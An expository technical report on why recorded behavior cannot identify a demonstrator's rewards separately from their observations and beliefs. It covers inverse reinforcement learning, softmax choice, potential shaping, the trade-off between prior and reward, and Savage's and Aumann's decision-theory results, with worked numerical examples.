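# Why behavior alone cannot identify a demonstrator's rewards together with their observations and beliefs

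## Rewards, observations, beliefs and what it means to identify them

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching a controller that minimizes it, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s as a way to determine utility functions, according to the short history in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). In machine learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Economists infer preferences to forecast how people will respond to an untried tax or price. Engineers infer them so that a machine can act as a human expert would, including in situations the expert never faced.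 The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, who survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a model of route preferences in Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips.

Actions depend on information as well as wants, which makes it hard to infer rewards from behavior. A driver who avoids the motorway may dislike motorways, or may have heard about a jam. The *demonstrator* is the person or system whose behavior is on record, and the *analyst* is whoever tries to infer the demonstrator's reward from that record.

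### The demonstrator who sees everything

The standard model of the demonstrator's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the demonstrator takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$, which economists call utility, gives a number for how much the demonstrator wants each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each action in each state.

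The worth of an action includes where it leads. Write $V(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The value of taking action $a$ there is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

An exact optimizer takes the action with the highest $Q$ every time. Real records don't look like that. Different people in the same recorded state do different things, and a model of exact optimization has no way to account for it. Most current work therefore assumes softmax choice, in which the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a precision parameter $\beta$:

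$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta Q(s,a')\}}.$$

When two actions differ in value by 1, a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 3$ takes it about 95% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches an exact optimizer. The value of a state under this rule is a smoothed maximum, $V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\{\beta Q(s,a)\}$.

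The two fields justify the formula differently. Economists assume that the demonstrator optimizes exactly, but that each action carries a small random bonus or penalty that the demonstrator sees and the analyst does not. If these shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the analyst observes softmax choices. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that the demonstrator gets an extra reward for keeping its actions varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the same reward function yields the same policy under both models when their scales are matched, so even in this simplest setting no record of states and actions can show which model describes the demonstrator.

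### The demonstrator who sees only signals

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the demonstrator receives a signal $o$ instead of seeing the state $s$. The observation model $O(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of each signal in each state. The demonstrator uses the signals to form a belief $b(s)$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

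A commuter can go to the ferry pier or drive. The ferry is cancelled one morning in five. The harbor office flies a red flag on 90% of the mornings when the ferry is cancelled and mistakenly on 10% of the mornings when it runs. The probability that the ferry is cancelled and the flag is flying is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the probability that the ferry is running and the flag is flying is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. When the commuter sees the flag, the belief that the ferry is cancelled therefore rises from 0.20 to $0.18/0.26$, or about 0.69. If there is no flag, the belief falls to $0.02/0.74$, or about 0.03.

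The commuter's choice depends on the expected reward of each option, given their belief about whether the ferry runs. Suppose going to the pier is worth 4 if the ferry runs and −2 if it doesn't, and driving is worth 1 either way. After a red flag, the pier is worth $0.31 \times 4 - 0.69 \times 2$, or about −0.15, and a softmax commuter with $\beta = 1$ goes there 24% of the time. With no flag, the pier is worth about 3.84, and the commuter goes there 94% of the time.

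The frequencies an analyst finds depend on what the analyst records. If the analyst logs the flag along with the commuter's choice, the commuter goes to the pier on 24% or 94% of mornings, depending on the flag. If the analyst logs only the choice and whether the ferry ran, the commuter goes on 31% of the cancelled mornings and 87% of the others, because each of these figures averages over mornings when the flag was right and mornings when it was wrong. Both pairs of numbers are policies in the sense used here, the probability of each action in each situation, but the situation is the state of the flag in the first pair and whether the ferry ran in the second.

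When the world also moves between signals, the demonstrator first projects the old belief forward and then applies the same rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The belief then replaces the state as the input to the demonstrator's policy, which assigns a probability to each action. The belief summarizes everything in the past that is relevant to the choice.

"Partial observability" has two meanings in this literature, which the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes. In the first, the analyst is missing data about the demonstration, as when a pillar blocks a camera's view of a person. In the second, the demonstrator acts on incomplete information, which remains a problem even if the analyst sees the whole demonstration. Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to such demonstrators. Their method computes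 the demonstrator's beliefs step by step, which requires all of the environment's transition probabilities, as *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The results are the demonstrator's actual beliefs only if the demonstrator reasons with the same probabilities and from the same signals.

### What it means to identify a reward

All the calculations above derive a policy from a reward function, a discount factor, a precision and a set of beliefs. Rawat and Rust define the identification problem as whether only one set of these inputs produces a given policy. Their answer is no, unless the analyst adds further restrictions.

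Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they imply the same recorded behavior. A kind of data identifies a reward function if an unlimited amount of it would determine the function, either uniquely or up to a stated set of harmless changes. An identifying assumption is a premise that the behavior itself does not establish and that rules out some of the equivalent explanations.

With three states and two actions, a policy has three free numbers, one per state, because the two action probabilities must add up to 1. The reward function has six numbers, the demonstrator's beliefs about how the world moves have twelve, and the discount factor is one more. A continuous map from these nineteen numbers to three cannot be one-to-one, so different combinations of them can produce the same policy. This count assumes that the demonstrator sees the state perfectly, and an unknown observation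 model would add more unknowns.

Having too little data is a separate problem from identification, and Cao and colleagues distinguish the two clearly. If every state keeps recurring, the analyst can count how often the demonstrator takes each action in it, and the observed fractions converge to the true policy. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities the same way, provided that every action keeps recurring too. With a long enough record the analyst knows both, and the remaining problem is to determine which reward functions lead to this policy, which is not a statistical question.

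*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. But this measure of error excludes changes in the reward that leave the demonstrator's behavior unchanged, and more demonstrations may not reduce the error along those directions.

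### Ambiguities that remain under full observation

Even if the demonstrator sees the state, and the analyst knows this as well as the transition probabilities and the discount factor, several reward functions still fit the demonstrator's behavior.

The simplest case is a constant reward. If every action in every state is worth the same, every action is optimal, so the reward is consistent with anything an exact optimizer does. Ng and Russell called the existence of multiple rewards that fit the same behavior "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing among them, such as preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that experiments don't help, since a constant reward is consistent with an exact optimizer's behavior in any number of environments.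 A softmax demonstrator with a constant reward would act uniformly at random, so an analyst who assumes softmax choice can rule out a constant reward if the behavior isn't uniform.

The units of reward are also arbitrary, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change how an exact optimizer behaves. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same incentives. For a softmax demonstrator, adding a constant still changes nothing, but doubling the rewards makes choices more decisive, just as doubling $\beta$ would, so behavior identifies only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the usual practice of setting the precision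 $\beta$ to 1, which sets the unit of reward.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The new reward adds the discounted expected value of $h$ in the next state and subtracts the value of $h$ in the current one. Let $h$ be 10 in town and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Arriving in town then adds 9 to the reward, each further step spent there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. These changes cancel over time for a demonstrator who starts outside town, although they make the demonstrator seem to like arriving and dislike leaving. If the demonstrator arrives and stays forever, the later losses of 1 per step have a discounted total of 9, which offsets the gain from arriving. If they leave at once, the loss of 10 comes one step later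 and is also discounted to 9. In general, the additions along any path have a discounted total of $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so no choice of action can change it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward may change which policy is optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe the first result as a rediscovery and list work by Porteus from 1975 alongside it. The converse concerns exact optimizers across environments in general. In one fixed environment, an exact optimizer's behavior is compatible with many more changes to the reward than shaping, because any change too small to alter which action is best leaves the behavior the same.

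With softmax choice the answer is complete. Cao and colleagues prove that the analyst can pick any function $v$ at all as the demonstrator's value function, and that exactly one reward then produces both that value function and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

One number per state remains free, which is three of the six numbers in the small example above, and all of this freedom is potential shaping. Suppose the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and $\beta = 1$. Setting $v$ to zero then gives rewards of $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$, which reproduce the behavior perfectly. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some chance, and it describes a demonstrator to whom the future makes no difference. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the analyst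 has found the right reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate the result for continuous states and actions: in a fixed environment, behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in cases that never occur.

Shaping is harmless for predicting the same demonstrator in the same environment. Rawat and Rust warn that it is no longer harmless when the transition probabilities change, because $r$ and $r_h$ can then imply different behavior.

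Each of these ambiguities is between two reward functions, with the demonstrator's information held fixed. An analyst can remove them all by fixing the precision and supplying the true reward of one action in every state, because the policy then determines the remaining rewards. But this last step requires knowing what the demonstrator was responding to. The commuter responds to a flag, so the frequencies of 31% and 87% depend on how reliable the flag is and how often the commuter expects cancellations, as much as on how much the commuter likes the ferry. An analyst who does not know what the commuter saw or believed can offset a change in one of these with a change in another, without changing the frequencies. This report is about that ambiguity between reward and information, which remains even when the precision, the units and the shaping function are settled.

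## How one policy fits many pairs of reward and information

Someone decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs $c$, getting caught in the rain without it costs $L$, and the person believes that the chance of rain is $p$. Taking the umbrella is then worth $-c$ and leaving it is worth $-pL$. Under softmax choice with a precision of 1, the logarithm of the odds of taking it is the difference between the two:

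$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{take})}{\pi(\text{leave})} = pL - c.$$

Suppose the analyst knows $c$ and can vary it by handing out lighter and heavier umbrellas. One person thinks rain has a 40% chance and puts the loss from a soaking at 10. Another thinks the chance is 80% and puts the loss at 5. For both, $pL = 4$, so both take the umbrella on 73% of mornings when $c = 3$ and on 27% when $c = 5$, and they match at every other value of $c$. The analyst can work out from their choices that $pL$ is 4, but not what $p$ or $L$ is. Someone who gives rain a 1% chance and puts the loss at 400 would also behave this way.

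The demonstrator's rewards and beliefs affect the choice only through the expected reward of each action, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$. Because this is a sum of products, a change in the probabilities $b(s)$ can offset a change in the rewards $r(s,a)$. Two pairs of rewards and beliefs that give the same expected rewards therefore produce the same policy. The record contains what the demonstrator did and in what circumstances, but not the probabilities or the rewards, so more data of the same kind will not help the analyst choose between the pairs.

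The premise about expected reward already helps the analyst, because it specifies how the demonstrator turns wants and beliefs into choices. If the demonstrator could be any planner, including a biased one, even more explanations would fit. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on mistakes, since both umbrella carriers reason correctly from what they believe. How far the ambiguity extends beyond the umbrella example depends on what the analyst is willing to vary.

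### Exchanging the prior for the reward

Take a demonstrator with prior belief $b(s)$, observation model $O(o \mid s)$ and reward $r(s,a)$. Now pick any other prior $b'(s)$ that gives every state some probability, and rescale the rewards to compensate:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}.$$

States that the new prior makes more likely get proportionally smaller rewards and penalties. Before any signal arrives, the expected reward of each action is exactly what it was. After a signal $o$, Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of that signal, which is $Z(o) = \sum_s b(s)\,O(o \mid s)$ under the old prior and $Z'(o)$ under the new one. The new prior cancels, leaving

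$$\sum_s b'(s \mid o)\, r'(s,a) = \frac{Z(o)}{Z'(o)} \sum_s b(s \mid o)\, r(s,a).$$

The factor in front is positive and the same for every action, so the best action after every signal is unchanged, and an exact optimizer with the new prior and reward behaves exactly as the old one did. This also works for a sequence of signals, as long as the state doesn't change. If the state does change, the rescaled reward has to depend on the initial state, which makes it a stranger preference to have.

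Decision theorists have long known about this exchange. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) shows that preferences stay the same if the probability of each state is multiplied by an arbitrary positive function $\gamma(s)$, the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and the utility in each state is divided by $\gamma(s)$. Because $\gamma$ is arbitrary, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. Theorems that derive a unique probability from choices rule out this exchange by assuming state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

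That assumption is sometimes plainly false. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed by illness. She privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year, and extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she bets on his recovery exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and gives him a 25% chance, since $0.1 \times 3$ is 25% of $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1$. An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), stresses that the problem remains even if some state-independent utility fits her choices perfectly. In this example one does, but with a belief of 25% instead of her actual 10%.

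Attributing the wrong prior to someone can do harm later. Karni gives the example of insurance where the client's own care affects the risk. An insurer who attributes the wrong prior to the client may still represent the client's current preferences correctly, but mispredict them once new information arrives. The insurer may then offer a revised policy that the client is willing to accept but that no longer gives the client a reason to behave as the insurer intended.

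Suppose an analyst thinks that the ferry commuter of the previous section expects a cancellation on half of all mornings instead of one in five. The exchange multiplies rewards by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ when the ferry runs and by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ when it doesn't. Adding the same number to both options in a state has no effect on choice, so the analyst can reset the reward for driving to 1 in both states. The pier is then worth 5.8 if the ferry runs and −0.2 if it doesn't, instead of 4 and −2. An exact optimizer with these rewards and beliefs drives after a red flag and goes to the pier otherwise, as the original commuter would.

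Softmax choice complicates this, because a softmax demonstrator responds to the size of the differences as well as their order. The factor $Z(o)/Z'(o)$ acts like a change in precision. It is 0.52 after a red flag and 1.48 without one, so the second commuter is less decisive on flag days and more decisive on the others:

| Believed chance of cancellation | Pier if the ferry runs | Pier if it doesn't | Goes to the pier after a red flag | Goes with no flag |
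|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | −2 | 24% | 94% |
| 50%, rewards rescaled by the exchange | 5.8 | −0.2 | 35% | 99% |
| 50%, rewards chosen to match the frequencies | 4.34 | −0.65 | 24% | 94% |

So for softmax demonstrators the exchange is generally exact only when they act on a single fixed belief, as the umbrella carrier does. (The exception is a pair of priors that predict every signal equally often, which can happen if there are more states than signals.)

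This doesn't solve the analyst's problem, as the last row of the table shows. The record gives two frequencies, but there are three unknowns: the prior and, in each of the two states, the advantage of the pier over driving. For any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the analyst can solve for rewards that reproduce both frequencies exactly. A third kind of flag would generally determine all three unknowns if the analyst knows the precision and how reliable the commuter believes each flag to be. If the commuter's beliefs about reliability are also unknown, a third kind of flag adds one more frequency but at least one more unknown, so it doesn't help the analyst.

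### A demonstrator who knows everything

The analyst can also assume that the demonstrator had full information. Under that assumption, the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ fits a softmax policy perfectly, even if the behavior came from ignorance, because the reward's formula doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator saw $s$.

In a record that omits the flag, the commuter goes to the pier on 31% of cancelled mornings and 87% of the others. An analyst who assumes the commuter is fully informed concludes that the pier beats driving by about 1.9 when the ferry runs and loses to it by only 0.8 when it doesn't. The true differences are 3 and −3. The analyst has mistaken the commuter's uncertainty for weaker preferences, including a weaker dislike of going to the pier when there is no ferry. The fit is perfect, so it gives the analyst no sign of the mistake. If the harbor office started flying a perfectly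 reliable flag, the commuter would go to the pier on about 5% of cancelled mornings, but the analyst would predict no change from 31%.

Logging the flag doesn't remove this explanation. The analyst then sees 24% and 94%, and under the log-policy reward the difference comes from a dislike of going to the pier under a red flag. Such a dislike is implausible, but the behavior doesn't rule it out. The analyst rules it out by assuming that people care about ferries and not about flags. In other cases it is less obvious whether something is a signal or something people want. A diner who picks the crowded restaurant may infer that the food is good, or may like crowds.

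When the reward is restricted, a model that assumes a fully informed demonstrator can fit the data clearly worse than one that doesn't. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) simulates 3,000 buses over 100 decision periods. The manager who decides when to replace an engine sees its mileage but not its condition, and forms a belief about the condition from how the mileage has grown. A model of a fully informed manager, with mileage as the state, had a log-likelihood of −301,750, compared with −262,973 for the model with a hidden condition. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, so closer to zero is better. On real records of buses with 1975 GMC engines, the scores were −4,495 and −3,819. The scores cover mileage as well as the manager's choices, so part of each gap probably comes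 from better predictions of mileage.

Even when the manager's choices depend on past mileage in a way that current mileage can't explain, this counts against full information only if the reward has to be a function of current mileage. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the reward $\log \pi(a \mid \text{history})$ again fits perfectly, and describes a manager who likes to replace engines after certain sequences of readings. Most analysts would immediately reject such a reward, I think rightly, but doing so requires an identifying assumption.

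### Beliefs that justify a given reward

The analyst can instead hold the reward fixed and vary the information. Suppose getting soaked has a reward of −10 and carrying the umbrella has a reward of −4. An exact optimizer takes the umbrella if it believes the chance of rain is above 40% and leaves it if the chance is below that, so each choice is optimal under some belief. If carrying the umbrella has a reward of −12 instead, leaving it is better whether or not it rains, so taking it is not optimal under any belief.

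In general, an action is a best response to some belief unless it is strictly dominated, meaning that another action, or a random mixture of actions, does strictly better in every state. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) credits this result to Wald and Pearce and extends it to sequences of actions, for an analyst who knows the utility function but not the prior or the signals.

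One of their examples shows why mixtures matter. A firm can bet on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it doesn't. It can also wait and bet later, which multiplies the payoff by a factor $\delta$ below 1. Waiting earns at most $5\delta$, while tossing a coin to choose a bet now earns 4 on average, whichever technology is right. So no information can justify waiting if $\delta$ is below 0.8. At 0.8 or above, waiting makes sense for a firm that starts at even odds and expects to learn the answer. An analyst who sees the firm wait therefore learns that $\delta$ is at least 0.8, without knowing what information the firm had.

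A sequence of actions can be justified even if another sequence would have done better in every state. In another of their examples, a project needs two rounds of investment at a cost of 1 each, and returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A chief executive invests once and then pulls out, losing 1 in either case. Never investing would have been better in every state, but the executive may have had good news before the first round and bad news after it. De Oliveira and Lamba show that a sequence is unjustifiable only if some rule for deviating, based only on the actions so far, improves on that sequence in every state and makes no other sequence worse. The rule "don't invest at all" fails this test because the executive would have to apply it before knowing how the second round would go. It would therefore make investing twice worse, by giving up a profit of 2 in good conditions.

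Choice frequencies impose tighter limits than a single choice does. Across many firms facing this project, at most two thirds can rationally invest and then pull out. Each firm that pulls out loses 1 and each that continues gains at most 2, so if fewer than a third continue, investing loses money on average and the firms should not have invested.

If the analyst also fixes the prior, fewer pairs of reward and information can explain the behavior. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes which combinations of utility function, prior and action frequencies some information could explain when the analyst doesn't see the state in which each action occurred. With umbrella costs of 10 and 4, an exact optimizer takes the umbrella only when they think the chance of rain is at least 40%. Suppose their prior chance of rain is 20%. Bayesian beliefs must average out to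 the prior, so their belief can be 40% or higher on at most half of all mornings. An exact optimizer who takes the umbrella on 60% of mornings therefore can't have both these costs and this prior, whatever forecasts they read.

Softmax choice gives similar bounds. In the opening example, the analyst learned that $pL = 4$. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, $L$ must be at least 4, and any larger $L$ also fits the behavior if $p = 4/L$. With more than two actions, a single belief has to reproduce several log-odds at once, which may be impossible for a given reward even if no action is dominated.

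A constant reward fits anything an exact optimizer does, whatever information the demonstrator had. Requiring the demonstrator to strictly prefer the chosen action rules out a constant reward, but the analyst can instead assign a reward of 1 to whatever the demonstrator did in each recorded situation and 0 to anything else. This reward also fits regardless of what the demonstrator believed about the weather.

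### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for a demonstrator who sees the state but may hold any beliefs about how the world moves. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, their total is

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|,$$

which covers the discount factor, the rewards, and the believed probability of each next state after each state and action. The policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes $1 + 30 + 400 = 431$ unknowns against 30 equations. Rawat and Rust describe this as having "more equations than unknowns", which reverses the two.

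The formula includes only three rewards per state, as if the analyst already knew the fourth, and it includes all ten next-state probabilities, although the last follows from the other nine. Counting all the rewards and only the free probabilities, as in the earlier three-state example, gives $1 + 40 + 360 = 401$. Either way, most of the unknowns are beliefs.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) encountered this ambiguity in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which estimates an expert's reward together with the expert's internal model of the environment. Their method can make the expert's actions look better than the alternatives either by raising the reward for those actions or by making the expert more optimistic about where they lead. They write that without a further constraint, one "cannot disentangle the effect of truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics".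 They add a prior that favors internal models which predict the recorded transitions well, and say that this helps "to some extent". The prior does little to constrain what the expert expected from actions missing from the record.

With 10 states and 5 possible signals, partial observation adds 40 unknowns for the observation model and 9 for the initial belief. It can also add equations, because if the analyst records the signals, the policy has separate choice probabilities for each history of signals. There are 5 histories after one signal, 25 after two and 125 after three, while the number of unknowns stays the same. So for a demonstrator who updates a belief over time, counting equations and unknowns doesn't settle whether the reward is identified.

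### When the analyst sees the demonstrator's signals

Chang and colleagues address this case directly. They prove that the reward function and hidden dynamics of a partially observed model "cannot be completely identified in general". The same theorem gives conditions under which they can be. The analyst must know

- how many hidden states there are,
- the demonstrator's initial belief,
- the discount factor,
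- the distribution of the random shocks that make choices look noisy, and
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

The data then determine the hidden dynamics and the rewards of all the other actions. A corollary covers problems that end after a known number of periods. For these problems, the analyst must also know the value of the reference action in the last period.

The proof first recovers the hidden dynamics from how often each signal follows each history. It then uses those dynamics to compute the demonstrator's belief at every point, and treats that belief as the state. The rest of the argument is the same as under full observation, where knowing the reward of one action in every state determines the other rewards. The expected reward is an average over hidden states, weighted by the belief, so choices made at different beliefs can be used to separate the reward in one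 state from the reward in another.

The analyst uses behavior only to infer the rewards. The analyst works out the demonstrator's beliefs from the signals, because the model assumes that the analyst sees every signal the demonstrator sees and that the demonstrator reasons with the true probabilities. So the theorem is consistent with the umbrella argument. If the manager also listens to the engine and nobody records what the manager hears, the analyst can no longer compute the manager's beliefs, and the theorem doesn't apply.

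One step of the theorem also requires demonstrators who start from different known beliefs, a condition missing from Chang and colleagues' claim that two periods of data suffice to identify the hidden dynamics, apart from a degenerate case. The condition is needed in the first period because the frequency of a signal is an average over hidden states. If two states are equally likely at the start, a signal with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in those states appears half the time, and so does one with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The simulated buses meet the condition because their initial beliefs are random, but demonstrators in a real record may not differ in this way.

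Knowing the initial belief matters less as the history grows. Chang and colleagues show that the belief's influence fades, so the set of estimates consistent with an unknown initial belief shrinks toward the truth. In their simulation, the estimated dynamics were within 0.1 of the true values after eight periods. This result requires a hidden state that keeps changing, so that old beliefs become less relevant. If the state never changes, the initial odds affect every later belief, and a change in the reward can still offset a change in the prior without altering an exact optimizer's behavior.

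### What "neither without the other" means

The common summary that an analyst can infer neither wants nor beliefs without already knowing the other is imprecise for an exact optimizer. If the reward is unrestricted, behavior excludes no prior that gives every state some chance. Even with unrestricted beliefs, though, behavior excludes any reward under which the demonstrator did something that no information could justify. For example, the umbrella carrier may believe almost anything about the rain, but can't be indifferent to getting wet.

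Knowing either the reward or the information is not always enough to find the other. It is enough in the umbrella example, where fixing $p$ leaves a single unknown. But suppose the ferry commuter gets no signals, and the analyst knows that the commuter expects the ferry to run 80% of the time. The analyst can then infer from the choices that the pier beats driving by 1.8 on average. An advantage of 3 when the ferry runs and −3 when it doesn't would give that average, but so would 2.5 and −1. To find the advantage in each state, the analyst needs to see the commuter choose under different beliefs.

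The summary is too strong in settings where behavior directly reveals part of the demonstrator's information. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, study experiments in which a person sees a tilted bar and reports its angle. Their model has a prior over angles, a noisy internal signal, and a loss function that penalizes errors and plays the role of the reward. They find that the reports identify the signal's precision even if the prior and the loss are both unknown. If people's reports for two nearby angles barely overlap, their signals must distinguish those angles well. The analyst can infer this because the experimenter knows the true angle on every trial and the reports vary continuously.

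Behavior still does not separate the prior from the loss. Hahn and colleagues consider losses equal to the size of the error raised to some power $k$. When the noise is small and the same on every trial, a model with power $k_1$ is indistinguishable from one with power $k_2$ and a prior multiplied by $J(\theta)^{(k_2-k_1)/4}$, where $J(\theta)$ measures how precisely the person perceives angle $\theta$. Going from squared error to the sixth power multiplies the inferred prior by $J(\theta)$ itself. People perceive horizontal and vertical bars most precisely, so an analyst who assumes the sixth power when people minimize squared error would conclude that they expect to see more of these bars than they really do. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) ran experiments with different pairs of prior and cost that have the same optimal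 policy. Their results supported Bayesian learning when people timed intervals, but not when they adapted their movements to a rotated visual display.

Hahn and colleagues can usually also recover the prior and the loss by varying the noise, for instance by showing the bar for longer or shorter times, though there are exceptions, including a standard model of how people judge durations. The result also depends on restricting the loss to a power of the error, so that a mistake of five degrees carries the same penalty at every angle. If the loss could vary freely with the true angle, a change in the prior could be offset by a change in the reward, and the reports would stay the same at every noise level.

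## What the theorems of decision theory do and do not fix

Decision theorists tried to measure wants and beliefs from choices long before machine learning researchers did. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s all proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. Savage's theorem of 1954 derives a unique probability and an almost unique utility from preferences, but only under a restriction that does not follow from those preferences. The theorem therefore does not show that choices alone are enough, though people often take it as proof that they are.

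### Savage's theorem

In Savage's framework, a state specifies everything the person is uncertain about, a consequence is something that may happen to them, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, a bet that pays $100 if it rains assigns $100 to every rainy state and $0 to every other state. The data are the person's preferences between all pairs of acts, which is far more than any real record of behavior contains.

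Savage's axioms require the person to rank acts consistently, and to ignore states in which two acts have the same consequence when comparing those acts. Two other axioms bear directly on beliefs:

- The person ranks consequences the same way in every state. If they prefer more money to less, they do so whether or not it rains.
- Their choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If they would rather bet on rain than on a home win for $100, they would also rather bet on rain for $5.

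If the preferences obey all the axioms, there is a probability $\pi$ and a utility function $u$ such that the person finds act $f$ at least as good as act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, so the expected-utility sum is really an integral. Only one probability distribution $\pi$ fits the preferences, and the utility function $u$ is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

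But the formula requires utility to be state-independent. Without that restriction, the exchange of prior for reward described earlier gives another pair of probability and utility for the same preferences. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the new pair is consistent with all of Savage's axioms, including the two listed above. The axioms are conditions on preferences, and the preferences haven't changed.

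A person's preferences may violate the axioms and so rule out a state-independent utility, but even when one does fit, the preferences can't establish that it is the right one. Karni concludes that we can't test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, even if the person has probabilistic beliefs and obeys every axiom. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, traces the common misreading of these probabilities as actual beliefs to the history of the field. Early theorists wanted to predict choices and to define subjective probability clearly, and the state-independent representation served both purposes. Applied researchers later adopted the same probability to measure what people actually believed.

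### Aumann's letter and the four husbands

Robert Aumann, an economist and game theorist, raised the problem in a private letter to Savage, published sixteen years later as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). The letter led to a standard example in which Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. An analyst offers Mr. Smith bets to learn what he thinks of her chances, but her death would change what money is worth to him.

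In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works out four ways in which the value of money to Mr. Smith might depend on whether his wife survives. In each, $x$ dollars are worth $x$ to him if she survives.

| If she dies, he will be | Worth of $x$ dollars to him then | Obeys Savage's axioms | His actual probability that she survives | Probability the bets imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | no | 50% | none |
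| ascetic | $-x$ | no | 67% | none |
| devastated | the same for every $x$ | yes | 50% | 100% |
| downhearted | $x/2$ | yes | 50% | 67% |

An analyst who tries to rank events by likelihood from the cautious husband's bets gets different answers for different prizes. For example, there might be a 10% chance that his wife comes home within a week, which can happen only if she survives. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on her coming home, which is worth $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ to him, than on her death, which is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, which is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{9} = 1.5$, than on her coming home, which is worth $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. The ascetic husband doesn't want money if his wife dies, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death. The analyst can see from either husband's bets that something is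 wrong.

The other two husbands give the analyst no such sign. The downhearted husband, like the wife of the paralyzed man earlier, bets as if money were worth the same to him either way, and so seems to give the operation a two-thirds chance. The devastated husband will pay nothing for a bet on his wife's death, as if he were certain she would live. His wife might want his opinion before agreeing to the operation, especially if he is a surgeon, as in Baccelli's telling, and his bets would dangerously mislead her about what he believes.

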